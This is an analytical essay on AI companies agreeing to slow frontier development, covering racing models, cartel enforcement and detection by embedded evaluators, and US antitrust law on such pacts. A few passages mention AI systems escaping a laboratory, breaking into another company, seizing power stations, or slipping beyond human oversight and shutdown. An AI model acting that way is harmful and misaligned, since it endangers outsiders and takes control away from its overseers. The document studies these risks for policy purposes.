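Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would gain by changing on its own. They begin with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/N. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e. But in the 1/N of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance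 when

s = μ / (eN),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With more rivals s falls, because a team that would rarely have won anyway has little to lose by gambling.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s, and e is the level of enmity between teams. The runner-up can win by dropping its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it, or it can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up gains nothing by undercutting as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is at least 1. At full enmity, a leader only 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% chance of disaster. Extra teams raise the danger here too, since the gap between the best two is usually smaller when there are more teams.

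With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. More teams can make the race safer if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. With enmity e = 0.5 and importance of skill μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

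Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, all of which favors an agreement. Their result on information complicates the case for one, because companies that report their progress to each other and then fall out know exactly how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that keeping progress secret makes trust harder to build. Evaluators could ease the problem by reporting whether a company had kept to its limit without revealing how good its models were.

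These percentages are not estimates for real AI companies. The model has a single race with a single winner, and no customers who might reward safety. Real companies can also test each other's released AI systems, so they already know a good deal about who is ahead. The largest difference is that they compete repeatedly, so each can respond to what the others did last time.

### Two companies that meet repeatedly

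Suppose two companies decide every quarter whether to pace or to race. The table gives one company's payoff each quarter, in assumed numbers.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 6 | 2 |
| Company races | 9 | 4 |

If they met only once, each would do better by racing, getting 9 instead of 6 if the rival slowed down and 4 instead of 2 if the rival raced. Both would race and get 4, although both could have had 6 by slowing down.

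Repetition can change this. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next quarter compared with this one. Suppose each company paces as long as the other does, and after the first breach both race forever. A company that keeps pacing gets 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ). A company that cheats gets 9 once and 4 from then on, for a total of 9 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if δ is at least 3/5.

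*Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) gives the general rule. Temptation is what a cheat gains in one round, here 9 − 6 = 3. Deterrence is what it loses in each later round, here 6 − 4 = 2. The agreement can hold if δ is at least temptation / (temptation + deterrence). The paper offers this rule as advice to antitrust authorities, who want such agreements to collapse, but the same arithmetic applies when supporters of pacing want one to hold.

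Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the cheat collects 9 for n quarters before its rival finds out, the condition becomes

δⁿ ≥ 3/5.

δ must be at least about 0.77 for n = 2 and about 0.88 for n = 4. Unreliable detection also raises the minimum δ, to 0.75 if the rival has only an even chance of noticing each quarter's cheating.

Ordinary business impatience wouldn't break the agreement, because at normal interest rates a company values the next quarter almost as much as this one. But δ, the weight a company gives the next quarter relative to this one, also falls if the company thinks the contest may soon end. If it sees a one-in-four chance each quarter that someone will win permanently, its δ is at most 0.75, which is too low to sustain the agreement if cheating can stay hidden for two quarters.

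Cheating may also be how someone wins for good. Suppose the rival catches the cheat after one quarter, but by then there is a probability q that the cheat has a permanent lead and will collect 9 forever. The agreement then holds only if

δ(1 − q) ≥ 3/5.

At q = 0.2, δ must be at least 0.75. If q is above 0.4, no amount of patience is enough. Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect a high q, since a company whose AI builds better AI could turn a small lead into a large one. Companies that expect recursive self-improvement would therefore find an agreement hard to keep, even though the same expectation makes one seem urgent.

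### What evaluators would have to catch

Embedded evaluators would help mostly by speeding up detection. An outsider might learn of a forbidden training run only when the company releases the model a year later, whereas an evaluator with a company laptop might see the run begin. In the example, cutting the delay from four quarters to one lowers the necessary δ from 0.88 to 0.6.

Evaluators would do less to prevent a permanent lead unless they raised the alarm before the training run gave the company its advantage. Mowshowitz fears a cycle in which each model trains the next and the time between models shrinks from a month to a week. An evaluator who reported once a quarter would then be about a dozen models late. To be useful, evaluators would have to continuously monitor how a company divides its compute and which models do its research, and they would need permission to warn the other members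 immediately. Under its present terms, Anthropic could redact a forbidden training run as a commercial secret, but the evaluators could still announce that something important had been redacted, which might be enough warning.

Evaluators also need a reason to be strict. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Mowshowitz, said auditors had told him for years that their top priority was to be invited back. But Mowshowitz argues that if evaluators call a dishonest model honest, users will expose the mistake within two days, and that METR is now so prominent that a company would lose more than it gained by shutting it out. Users can only expose mistakes about released models, however, and a company breaking a pacing agreement would be training an unreleased one.

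Once the evaluators have caught a company cheating, someone has to punish it. In the example, the only punishment is that the other company starts racing too, which brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce. Karpf notes that bank supervisors are backed by serious government penalties. A fine of 3, collected in the quarter of the breach, would cancel the gain from a single quarter's cheating, so the agreement would hold at any δ. If cheating gave a company a permanent lead, the fine would have to be much larger, or someone would have to forbid the company to use the new model. A government can do that far more easily than a rival can, which is a good argument for a supervised agreement over a private one.

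### What price cartels can teach

Price cartels have long had the same trouble. Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that a cartel has to enforce any agreement its members could profit by breaking, and that enforcement mostly means detecting cheating. A member cheats by secretly cutting its price, but it has to tell its customers about the cut, and they may tell its rivals. If each price cut has a 1% chance of reaching a rival, the chance that at least one does is 63% after 100 cuts, and it is almost certain after 1,000. Some cartels inspected their members' accounts, but Stigler thought this gave only limited assurance. He considered the basic evidence of cheating to be that a seller was getting business it would not otherwise have had.

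This evidence would come too late in AI. A company can train a forbidden model without telling customers, and none will switch to it from a competitor until it releases the model. Employees are the closest substitute for customers as a source of evidence. If 100 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, Stigler's formula again gives a 63% chance that at least one will. But that chance falls as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people need to know about the run.

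AI companies would also have very little data for detecting cheating. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) illustrates the problem with a game of dice. A player who should lose 30% of rounds may just be unlucky if he loses 20 out of 50, but he should suspect the die if he loses 400 out of 1,000. Sellers with thousands of transactions can wait for the pattern to become clear. AI companies release only a few major models a year, and a rival's sudden improvement could come from a good idea. If the others mistook it for cheating, they might end a working agreement.

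Another difference is that a company can reverse a price cut but cannot fully undo training a model. Stigler expected price cuts to disappear once rivals detected them, because the rivals would match them. A company that has trained a model can delete the weights, but its researchers will remember what they learned.

Stigler's preferred method is more encouraging. He thought cartels did best when they fixed each member's share of the market, inspected its output and compensated for any departures from that share, provided the output was easy to inspect. Compute is a reasonable equivalent of output, since a company can hardly hide a $38 billion data center. But it can quietly switch chips from serving customers to training, so inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing.

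He also observed that a cartel with weak enforcement has to keep its price close to the competitive level, so that members have little reason to cheat. A weakly enforced pacing agreement would have to be mild for the same reason. Altman has promised progress that is rapid but slower than it could be. That promise might well hold, but it wouldn't gain much time.

### Why cooperation might speed research up

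Some agreements between rivals make them do more research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that choose how much research to do and then compete to sell their products. Part of each firm's research benefits the other (a spillover), but a firm that decides alone ignores its rival's benefit. Firms that plan their research together consider that benefit, and they spend more than they would separately if spillovers are large. They spend less if spillovers are small, because research then mainly takes business from the rival. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin later restated both results in an erratum because a reversed inequality sign had obscured the result for small spillovers.

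Alignment research probably has large spillovers. Amodei's race to the top depends on companies adopting safety techniques that others have published. So the model supports letting companies do alignment research jointly, because they would probably do more of it.

The effect of cooperation on capability research is harder to predict. If companies can keep their methods secret, planning this research together would reduce it, as supporters of pacing want. But followers learn a lot by studying and distilling the leaders' models, so some of the benefit clearly goes to competitors. Leaders who pooled their capability research might even progress faster. General permission to cooperate on research is therefore a poor way to slow AI down, and an agreement to slow down needs an explicit limit.

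The 1988 model also leaves out harm that research might do to outsiders, such as an AI system escaping from a laboratory and breaking into another company. In the model, when spillovers are large, firms that cooperate on research also produce more, which brings output closer to the best level for society. But if AI research can seriously harm outsiders, the amount that suits the companies and their customers may be too much for everyone else.

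### The companies that stay out

*Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither Meta nor Microsoft publicly accepted the proposal to coordinate. But both have people who sympathize with its aims. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the industry's turn toward caution responsible, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July petition (Fortune, 2026). Both companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members, according to Felstead, voluntarily share information about safety.

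Zuckerberg objects to coordination more than to caution. He wants companies to devote most of their compute to serving people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement, and doing so would slow Meta down to some extent. But he hasn't promised his rivals anything. If Meta raced while the others slowed down, each of them would be like the company that gets 2 in the example. Price cartels have the same problem when an outsider sells more while the members limit their output. Congress could pass a law that binds Meta, but it would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek in China.

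*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that a credible pause would need several companies in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped. At Davos, Amodei called an enforceable mutual slowdown very hard to achieve.

How much this matters depends on how fast the outsiders improve without the leaders' help. Suppose the outsiders are 7 points behind the leaders on a capability index and everyone gains 14 points a year. The leaders then agree to slow to 7 points a year. If the outsiders keep gaining 14, they catch up in one year. The leaders would have made the same progress in six months at their old speed, so slowing down gives them six more months for safety work.

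Followers that rely on distillation would slow down too. The next table assumes that their progress from copying rises and falls with the leaders' speed.

| Share of followers' progress that comes from copying | Followers' new speed, points a year | Time until they catch up | Time the leaders gain before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 1 year | 6 months |
| Half | 10.5 | 2 years | 1 year |
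| All | 7 | Never | No limit |

In the last row the gap stays at 7 points, but the followers need a year to cover it instead of six months. Nobody knows which row best describes Chinese developers. Even the followers in the first row would probably slow down as they caught up, because they would have to pay for the failed experiments that leaders pay for now.

Amodei's hope of gaining a year or two is therefore realistic only if followers depend heavily on copying or if something else holds them back. Export controls on chips or a crackdown on distillation might do that. If the crackdown worked completely, the followers in the middle row would gain only the 7 points a year from their own research, and the gap would stop closing.

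Members could protect themselves by agreeing to return to full speed once the gap had shrunk to 3 points. If the followers did not depend on copying at all, the gap would shrink to that size after about seven months, and the leaders would have gained about three and a half months.

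## What antitrust law says about an agreement to slow down

Definite terms make an agreement to slow down easier to keep, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had made one. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire" of a coordinated pause.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade a little, since a farmer who has promised the harvest to one mill cannot sell it to another. Courts therefore read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. A judge has to decide whether the companies made an agreement and, if so, whether it restrained competition unreasonably. Some agreements that restrict competitors are lawful, such as sports teams' agreements on how many players each may field, because without such rules the teams would have no games to sell.

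AI companies can't rely on a friendly administration to protect them from antitrust cases. As Felstead explains, the Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue on their own. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss.

### What counts as an agreement

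Competitors can make an illegal agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In the 1930s a manager of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on each letter, and asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for certain films. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved that they had discussed it with each other, but in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) the Supreme Court found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same letter and went along with a plan that made little sense unless the others joined in.

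Companies may still copy one another. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued regional telephone companies for staying out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company had its own reasons not to expand, and the customers had offered no facts suggesting an agreement. Since then, plaintiffs have needed such facts before they can demand a company's internal documents.

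An invitation that nobody accepts does not violate section 1, but the FTC has sometimes acted against one under a separate law on unfair methods of competition. A company can face such action even for a proposal it makes in public. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a public call with investors to describe the terms on which Valassis would end a price war.

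OpenAI's charter shows how a promise can turn into an agreement. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and to help it. If OpenAI only stopped competing, it would be acting alone. But the rival would presumably have to consent to the help, as Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. The two would then have an agreement under which one of them stops competing.

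### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually treated this way. The Supreme Court's reason, in a passage Felstead quotes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), is that these practices are highly likely to be anticompetitive. Judges would learn little from a long trial, and companies benefit from knowing exactly what they must not do.

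Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market, usually by showing that the companies in it have enough of the market for their restraint to matter. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have produced the same benefits. Courts sometimes use a shortened version of this analysis when the harm is obvious.

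Companies can win under the rule of reason, but they aren't guaranteed to. In the 1984 case, the National Collegiate Athletic Association had limited how many football games its colleges could show on television. The Court declined to apply the per se rule because a sports league can't exist without some agreements among its members, but it still struck down the limit.

A joint pause in AI development looks like an output restriction, which would make it illegal per se. Felstead notes that courts have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to types of arrangements they had little experience with, and no American court has ruled on an agreement to delay a technology because it might escape human control. The companies would ask the court to apply the rule of reason instead, but they would still have to persuade it to count safety as a benefit.

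### The engineers who argued that competition was dangerous

The Supreme Court has already heard a safety defense much like the one AI companies would raise. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, roughly 12,000 of them consulting engineers who designed buildings, bridges and other projects. Its code of ethics forbade members to submit competitive bids. Clients had to choose an engineer on reputation before discussing the fee. If they couldn't agree on a fee, they could move on to another engineer, but they could never compare prices before choosing.

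The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society did not deny having the rule, but argued that engineers who competed on price would win work with unrealistically low bids, then cut corners to make the job pay, and people would die in badly designed structures. The trial judge declined to decide whether this was true because he considered the rule illegal either way.

In 1978 the Supreme Court agreed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgment that competition produces better goods and services as well as lower prices. A court applying the rule of reason may ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition itself is good. Stevens called the society's argument that competition was bad for engineering "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He added that an exception for dangerous products and services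 would leave little of the Act. Engineers who thought price competition was unsafe could take their argument to Congress.

Supporters of pacing likewise argue that rivalry makes AI companies careless and that the companies should therefore agree to compete less. Felstead suggests that a court might be more charitable to AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The size of the risk does distinguish AI from engineering. The harm to outsiders helps the companies less, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the society's rule still failed.

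The companies' best precedent is probably *United States v. Brown University*, a 1993 decision by the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. The Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, to avoid bidding against each other for the most gifted. The Ivy League universities settled, but MIT fought the case. The appeals court ordered a new trial at which the judge would have to take fuller account of MIT's argument that the agreement let more poor students attend. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, don't have to follow that decision, but they do have to follow *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). In that case, all nine Supreme Court justices cited the engineers' case and rejected the argument that the social value of college sports justified relaxing the Sherman Act for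 them.

### The carmakers and pollution controls

On January 10, 1969, the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of conspiring for about 15 years to hold back devices that reduced air pollution. Los Angeles had severe smog, and the carmakers had told the public that they were working on it together. In 1955, they had agreed to share their patents on pollution controls with one another free of charge.

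The government alleged that the carmakers' cooperation held back pollution controls. It said they had agreed not to compete in developing the devices, to install them only on a date that suited everyone, and not to advertise one company's progress at the others' expense. Under such an agreement, a carmaker would have had little to gain from a cleaner engine. The government also alleged that the companies could have equipped cars nationwide with a simple device to control crankcase fumes for the 1962 model year but agreed to wait until 1963, and that in 1964 they agreed to tell California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models.

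Companies that did not build cars spoiled that last plan. California law required exhaust controls starting about a year after the state approved at least two, and in June 1964 the state approved four, all made by such companies. The carmakers soon announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models after all.

The carmakers settled in the fall of 1969, before trial, without admitting anything. They promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls, let others use their existing pollution-control patents without paying royalties, and accepted limits on exchanging technical secrets and on making joint statements to regulators about emission standards. Many city and state officials had wanted a trial because a verdict against the carmakers, unlike the settlement, would have helped them sue for damages.

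The settlement is a weak precedent because no court ruled on the facts. But it shows that the government was willing to treat a joint delay of a technology as an antitrust offense even though nobody had fixed a price or limited the number of cars. The carmakers were accused of delaying a safety improvement, whereas the AI companies would be delaying a source of danger, so the public interest favors their delay. Section 1 does not make that distinction, but prosecutors can when they choose their cases.

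The case is also a warning about joint safety work. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, rivals who pool research with large spillovers do more of it, but the carmakers pooled their research and, if the government was right, did less. AI companies that share alignment research would face less antitrust risk if each stayed free to do more than the others and to say so publicly.

### Buist v. Anthropic

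On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California and want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Their only claim is under section 1. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that they are asking for triple damages and an injunction (a court order to stop).

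The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition. Their theory is that a subscriber pays for both the best current model and a stream of improvements, so if the companies agree to slow the improvements and charge the same, the subscriber gets less for the money. They call the difference a quality-adjusted overcharge, and don't allege that anyone's bill went up. In principle this is sound economics, because charging the same price for a worse product is equivalent to raising the price.

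The evidence is unusual. The plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. They also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for one prove the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. That inference seems unfair to Amodei, since a careful company would also ask for permission before acting.

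The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they object only to the "shortcut" of companies restraining themselves collectively. They also don't object to companies asking the government for rules or for an exemption, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

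The plaintiffs must first prove an agreement, but the public replies may amount only to a shared opinion. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which commits SpaceXAI to nothing. OpenAI's one definite promise, to admit evaluators, does not slow anything down. *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs, because each company knew that the others had received the same invitation. But the film distributors in that case then carried out the plan, and the plaintiffs would have to show that the AI companies did too.

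The plaintiffs also have trouble showing harm. As Levine explains, they concede that any effect on products has not yet appeared, since models take months to develop. The record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 has come out since, which is evidence against a slowdown already under way. To calculate damages, an expert would have to estimate how good the models would otherwise have been. The request for an injunction is stronger, because a plaintiff can ask a court to prevent a threatened loss.

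Some of their evidence may also be useless to them in court. They cite the July petition as an early sign of coordination, but it was a request for the US government to act, and the law generally protects people who make such requests.

No court had tested any of the allegations by early October. As of October 3, all four companies had received the complaint, but none had answered it. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference was set for December 23 before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins. Even if the plaintiffs lose, company lawyers will remember how quickly they sued.

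### Lawful routes and their limits

Companies can safely lobby together for a law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign to get laws passed against the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from petitioning the government together, even if they hope to hurt a rival. AI companies could therefore jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, but they could not agree to observe the limit while Congress was considering it.

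A private standards body does not count as the government either. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its widely adopted code. The steel pipe makers claimed the antitrust immunity that covers lobbying the government, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim. The industry standards body that Hassabis proposed would also risk antitrust liability if its members used it to hold back a competitor.

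Officials cannot exempt companies from the Sherman Act by informally approving what they do. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Court said the companies would have no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the scheme, because Congress had provided a way to get approval and they had not used it. This limits the legal protection that companies can get from President Trump's signature on the White House Accord or from an informal "narrow waiver." Even if the Justice Department decides not to sue, subscribers still can.

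Companies can ask for the Justice Department's view in advance by requesting a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't say. A favorable letter would help, but the department can change its mind, and the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* puts the wait for a letter at months in many cases, too long for researchers who have just discovered a danger in a model.

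The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives more protection, but only for joint research and production. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the members have notified the government, a successful plaintiff collects its actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks companies that design safety tests together or compare benchmarks would probably qualify, though informal cooperation may not, because the main protection covers only people making or carrying out a contract.

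A pause would probably not qualify. The act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products. It also excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as an agreement to slow down would.

A less familiar route is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors if it finds a possible direct threat to national defense. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records of them. Members get a defense against antitrust suits, including private ones, for what they do under the agreement. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

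That agreement was meant to get more equipment to the people who needed it, whereas an agreement to slow AI down would restrict supply. But the act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so it arguably covers an agreement to hold back a model that could take over power stations. The larger obstacle is that the administration would have to sponsor the agreement, and Trump opposes a slowdown.

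### Proposals for an exemption

Because the existing routes are poorly suited to a coordinated slowdown, the companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" means creating barriers that keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had already objected in September, though *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion.

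Felstead wants something narrower than a general exemption. His most ambitious proposal is to amend the research act so that it also covers pauses. An agreement would qualify if it was demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, limited in time, and open to review, for instance after a company discovered that a new model had a dangerous ability. He also wants Congress to protect companies that share information about AI dangers, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015. In the meantime, he suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. He notes that Ferguson voted against withdrawing them.

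The amendment would exempt a pause from the per se rule, but a court would still apply the rule of reason, and after the engineers' case it might not count safety as a benefit. A company could comply fully with the amended act and still lose an antitrust suit. To prevent that, Congress would have to tell judges to weigh the reduction in risk or make compliance a complete defense.

A bill that Just Security describes takes the second course. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act with two House members on July 23, 2026. The article's authors are not neutral, since their institute advised the sponsors. The bill protects cooperation only against a list of security risks:

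- theft or use of AI as a weapon by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including distillation, if it seriously threatens national security;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- certain serious dangers to critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or turn it off;
- AI improving itself in a way that creates one of those dangers;
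- weak protection against unauthorized access, if it creates one of those dangers or one of the four countries directs the access.

Companies could share information about these risks and help each other deal with them. They could also agree to delay developing or releasing a model, if they told the Justice Department first. In court, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to address a listed risk. The department could still ask a judge to stop the cooperation, for example if it was likely to make the risk worse.

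The bill covers fewer subjects than Felstead's proposals, which could extend to any frontier safety risk, but it protects companies better on the subjects it covers. Its main weakness for companies is the requirement that safety be an agreement's "exclusive" purpose. A plaintiff would quote to the jury Amodei's remark that companies need not lose any commercial advantage by coordinating their pace. A company that also saved a few billion dollars on compute would have difficulty proving that the saving played no part in its decision. The requirement is strict for a good reason, though, because almost any cartel among AI companies could claim safety as one of its purposes.

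It is unclear how much cooperation antitrust law prevents today. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame company lawyers for the lack of cooperation. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. Some of this evidence comes from people who want an exemption, and rivals have other reasons not to talk to each other. Felstead himself thinks most forms of safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. Clear guidance might be enough for those. But guidance does not stop private lawsuits, which is why Congress passed a cybersecurity law 20 months after the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidance on the subject in April 2014.

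### An example: a 90-day wait

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agree that when any of them finishes a new model, it will wait 90 days before using that model to build the next one. Outside evaluators will study the model in the meantime. The company may sell the new model immediately and keep doing research with its older models.

If the four sign a document, a plaintiff can easily prove an agreement. If Anthropic merely adopts the rule and the others copy it, all four have a good defense under *Twombly*, provided each had its own reason to wait. If Anthropic announces that it will wait only as long as the others do, and they then wait, their conduct looks much more like that in the Texas cinemas case.

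Next the court has to choose a test. The plaintiff will ask for the per se rule, calling the wait an output restriction because it holds back the next generation of products. The companies will reply that they have limited only one way of doing research, not what they sell or when they sell it, and that judges have no experience with such a limit. This reply is reasonable, and better than any they could offer for a ban on training, but their lawyers could not promise that it would work.

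Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff has to show how much the wait costs customers. Suppose research goes *k* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and the next model would take more than 90 days to build in any case. Working with the old model for 90 days gets through work that would have taken 90/*k* days with the new one. The next model is therefore late by

90 × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

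The delay is 30 days if the new model makes research one and a half times as fast, and 60 days if it makes research three times as fast. So the delay does little harm unless AI is greatly speeding up its own development. That is also when supporters of pacing most want a delay and when a plaintiff can claim the most harm.

The damages could be large even for a short delay. If the next model were worth $5 a month more to each of ten million subscribers and arrived a month late, they would lose $50 million. The court would triple that to $150 million, and each of the four companies could be liable for the whole amount.

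The companies could argue that customers can switch to Meta or to a Chinese open-weight model, so the four of them lack the power to harm the market. If that is true, the wait will also do less to slow the industry. They could also argue that 90 days of testing makes their models more reliable, and a court would consider this because customers pay for reliability. The plaintiff would answer that each company could test for 90 days without an agreement. The companies would then have to give their real reason, which is that none of them dares to wait while the others continue, and the Supreme Court rejected that reason in 1978.

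Small changes to the arrangement could alter the result:

| Version of the 90-day wait | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone to wait | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| The four promise each other to wait | Risk of per se illegality; under the rule of reason, safety alone is a poor defense |
| Each signs with the same auditor, who tells all four to wait when one model fails a test | Still risky, with a somewhat better argument for the rule of reason |
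| The four ask Congress for the rule and do not wait until it passes | Lawful petitioning |
| The government sponsors the wait under the Defense Production Act | A defense in court, if officials make the required findings |
| The four notify the Justice Department under the Schiff–Banks bill | A defense in court, if the bill becomes law and they can prove that safety was their only purpose |
| A statute requires the wait | Lawful, because the companies are obeying the law |

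The version with a shared auditor comes from a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead analyzes. An independent auditor with fixed tests leaves the companies less room to favor themselves. But when one company's failed test stops another's work, the effect is much the same as if the two had agreed directly to that arrangement. Embedded evaluators who only report their findings would not cause this problem, but they would if their reports triggered a wait at every company they worked in.

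A statute is the safest option for the companies, and Felstead considers it the cleanest solution, though he doubted in June that Congress would act soon. Congress itself would have to decide which models to delay and for how long.

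## A legal ban or speed limit on building stronger AI

Congress could restrain AI development in at least four ways. It could ban AI above some level of ability, pause development until certain conditions hold, limit how fast models improve, or give an agency the power to block individual models. A ban might put some companies out of business even if they could easily operate under a speed limit.

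### Four kinds of restraint

A ban forbids anyone to build AI above a certain level of capability. The best-known proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. Companies could keep improving their models as long as they fell short of superintelligence.

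A pause stops development at its present level until a condition is met. Paul Christiano, a former head of the US government's AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, argued for one in November, speaking for himself. In Patel's summary (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he proposes that the labs pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that produce a stronger model from the same chips. Christiano fears that if a lab built very powerful AI and held it back for safety, thieves could steal the model or the methods, and the lab's caution would achieve nothing. He was appealing to the labs, but Congress could write the same condition into law.

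A speed limit lets development continue more slowly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 30 proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer. The developer could still sell the new model immediately, as in the earlier example of four companies that agree to wait 90 days.

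A power to block individual models takes effect only when an official uses it. The Commerce Department did something similar in June 2026, when it restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's legal analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. In practice, this export control amounted to a recall, because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice and switched both models off for everyone.

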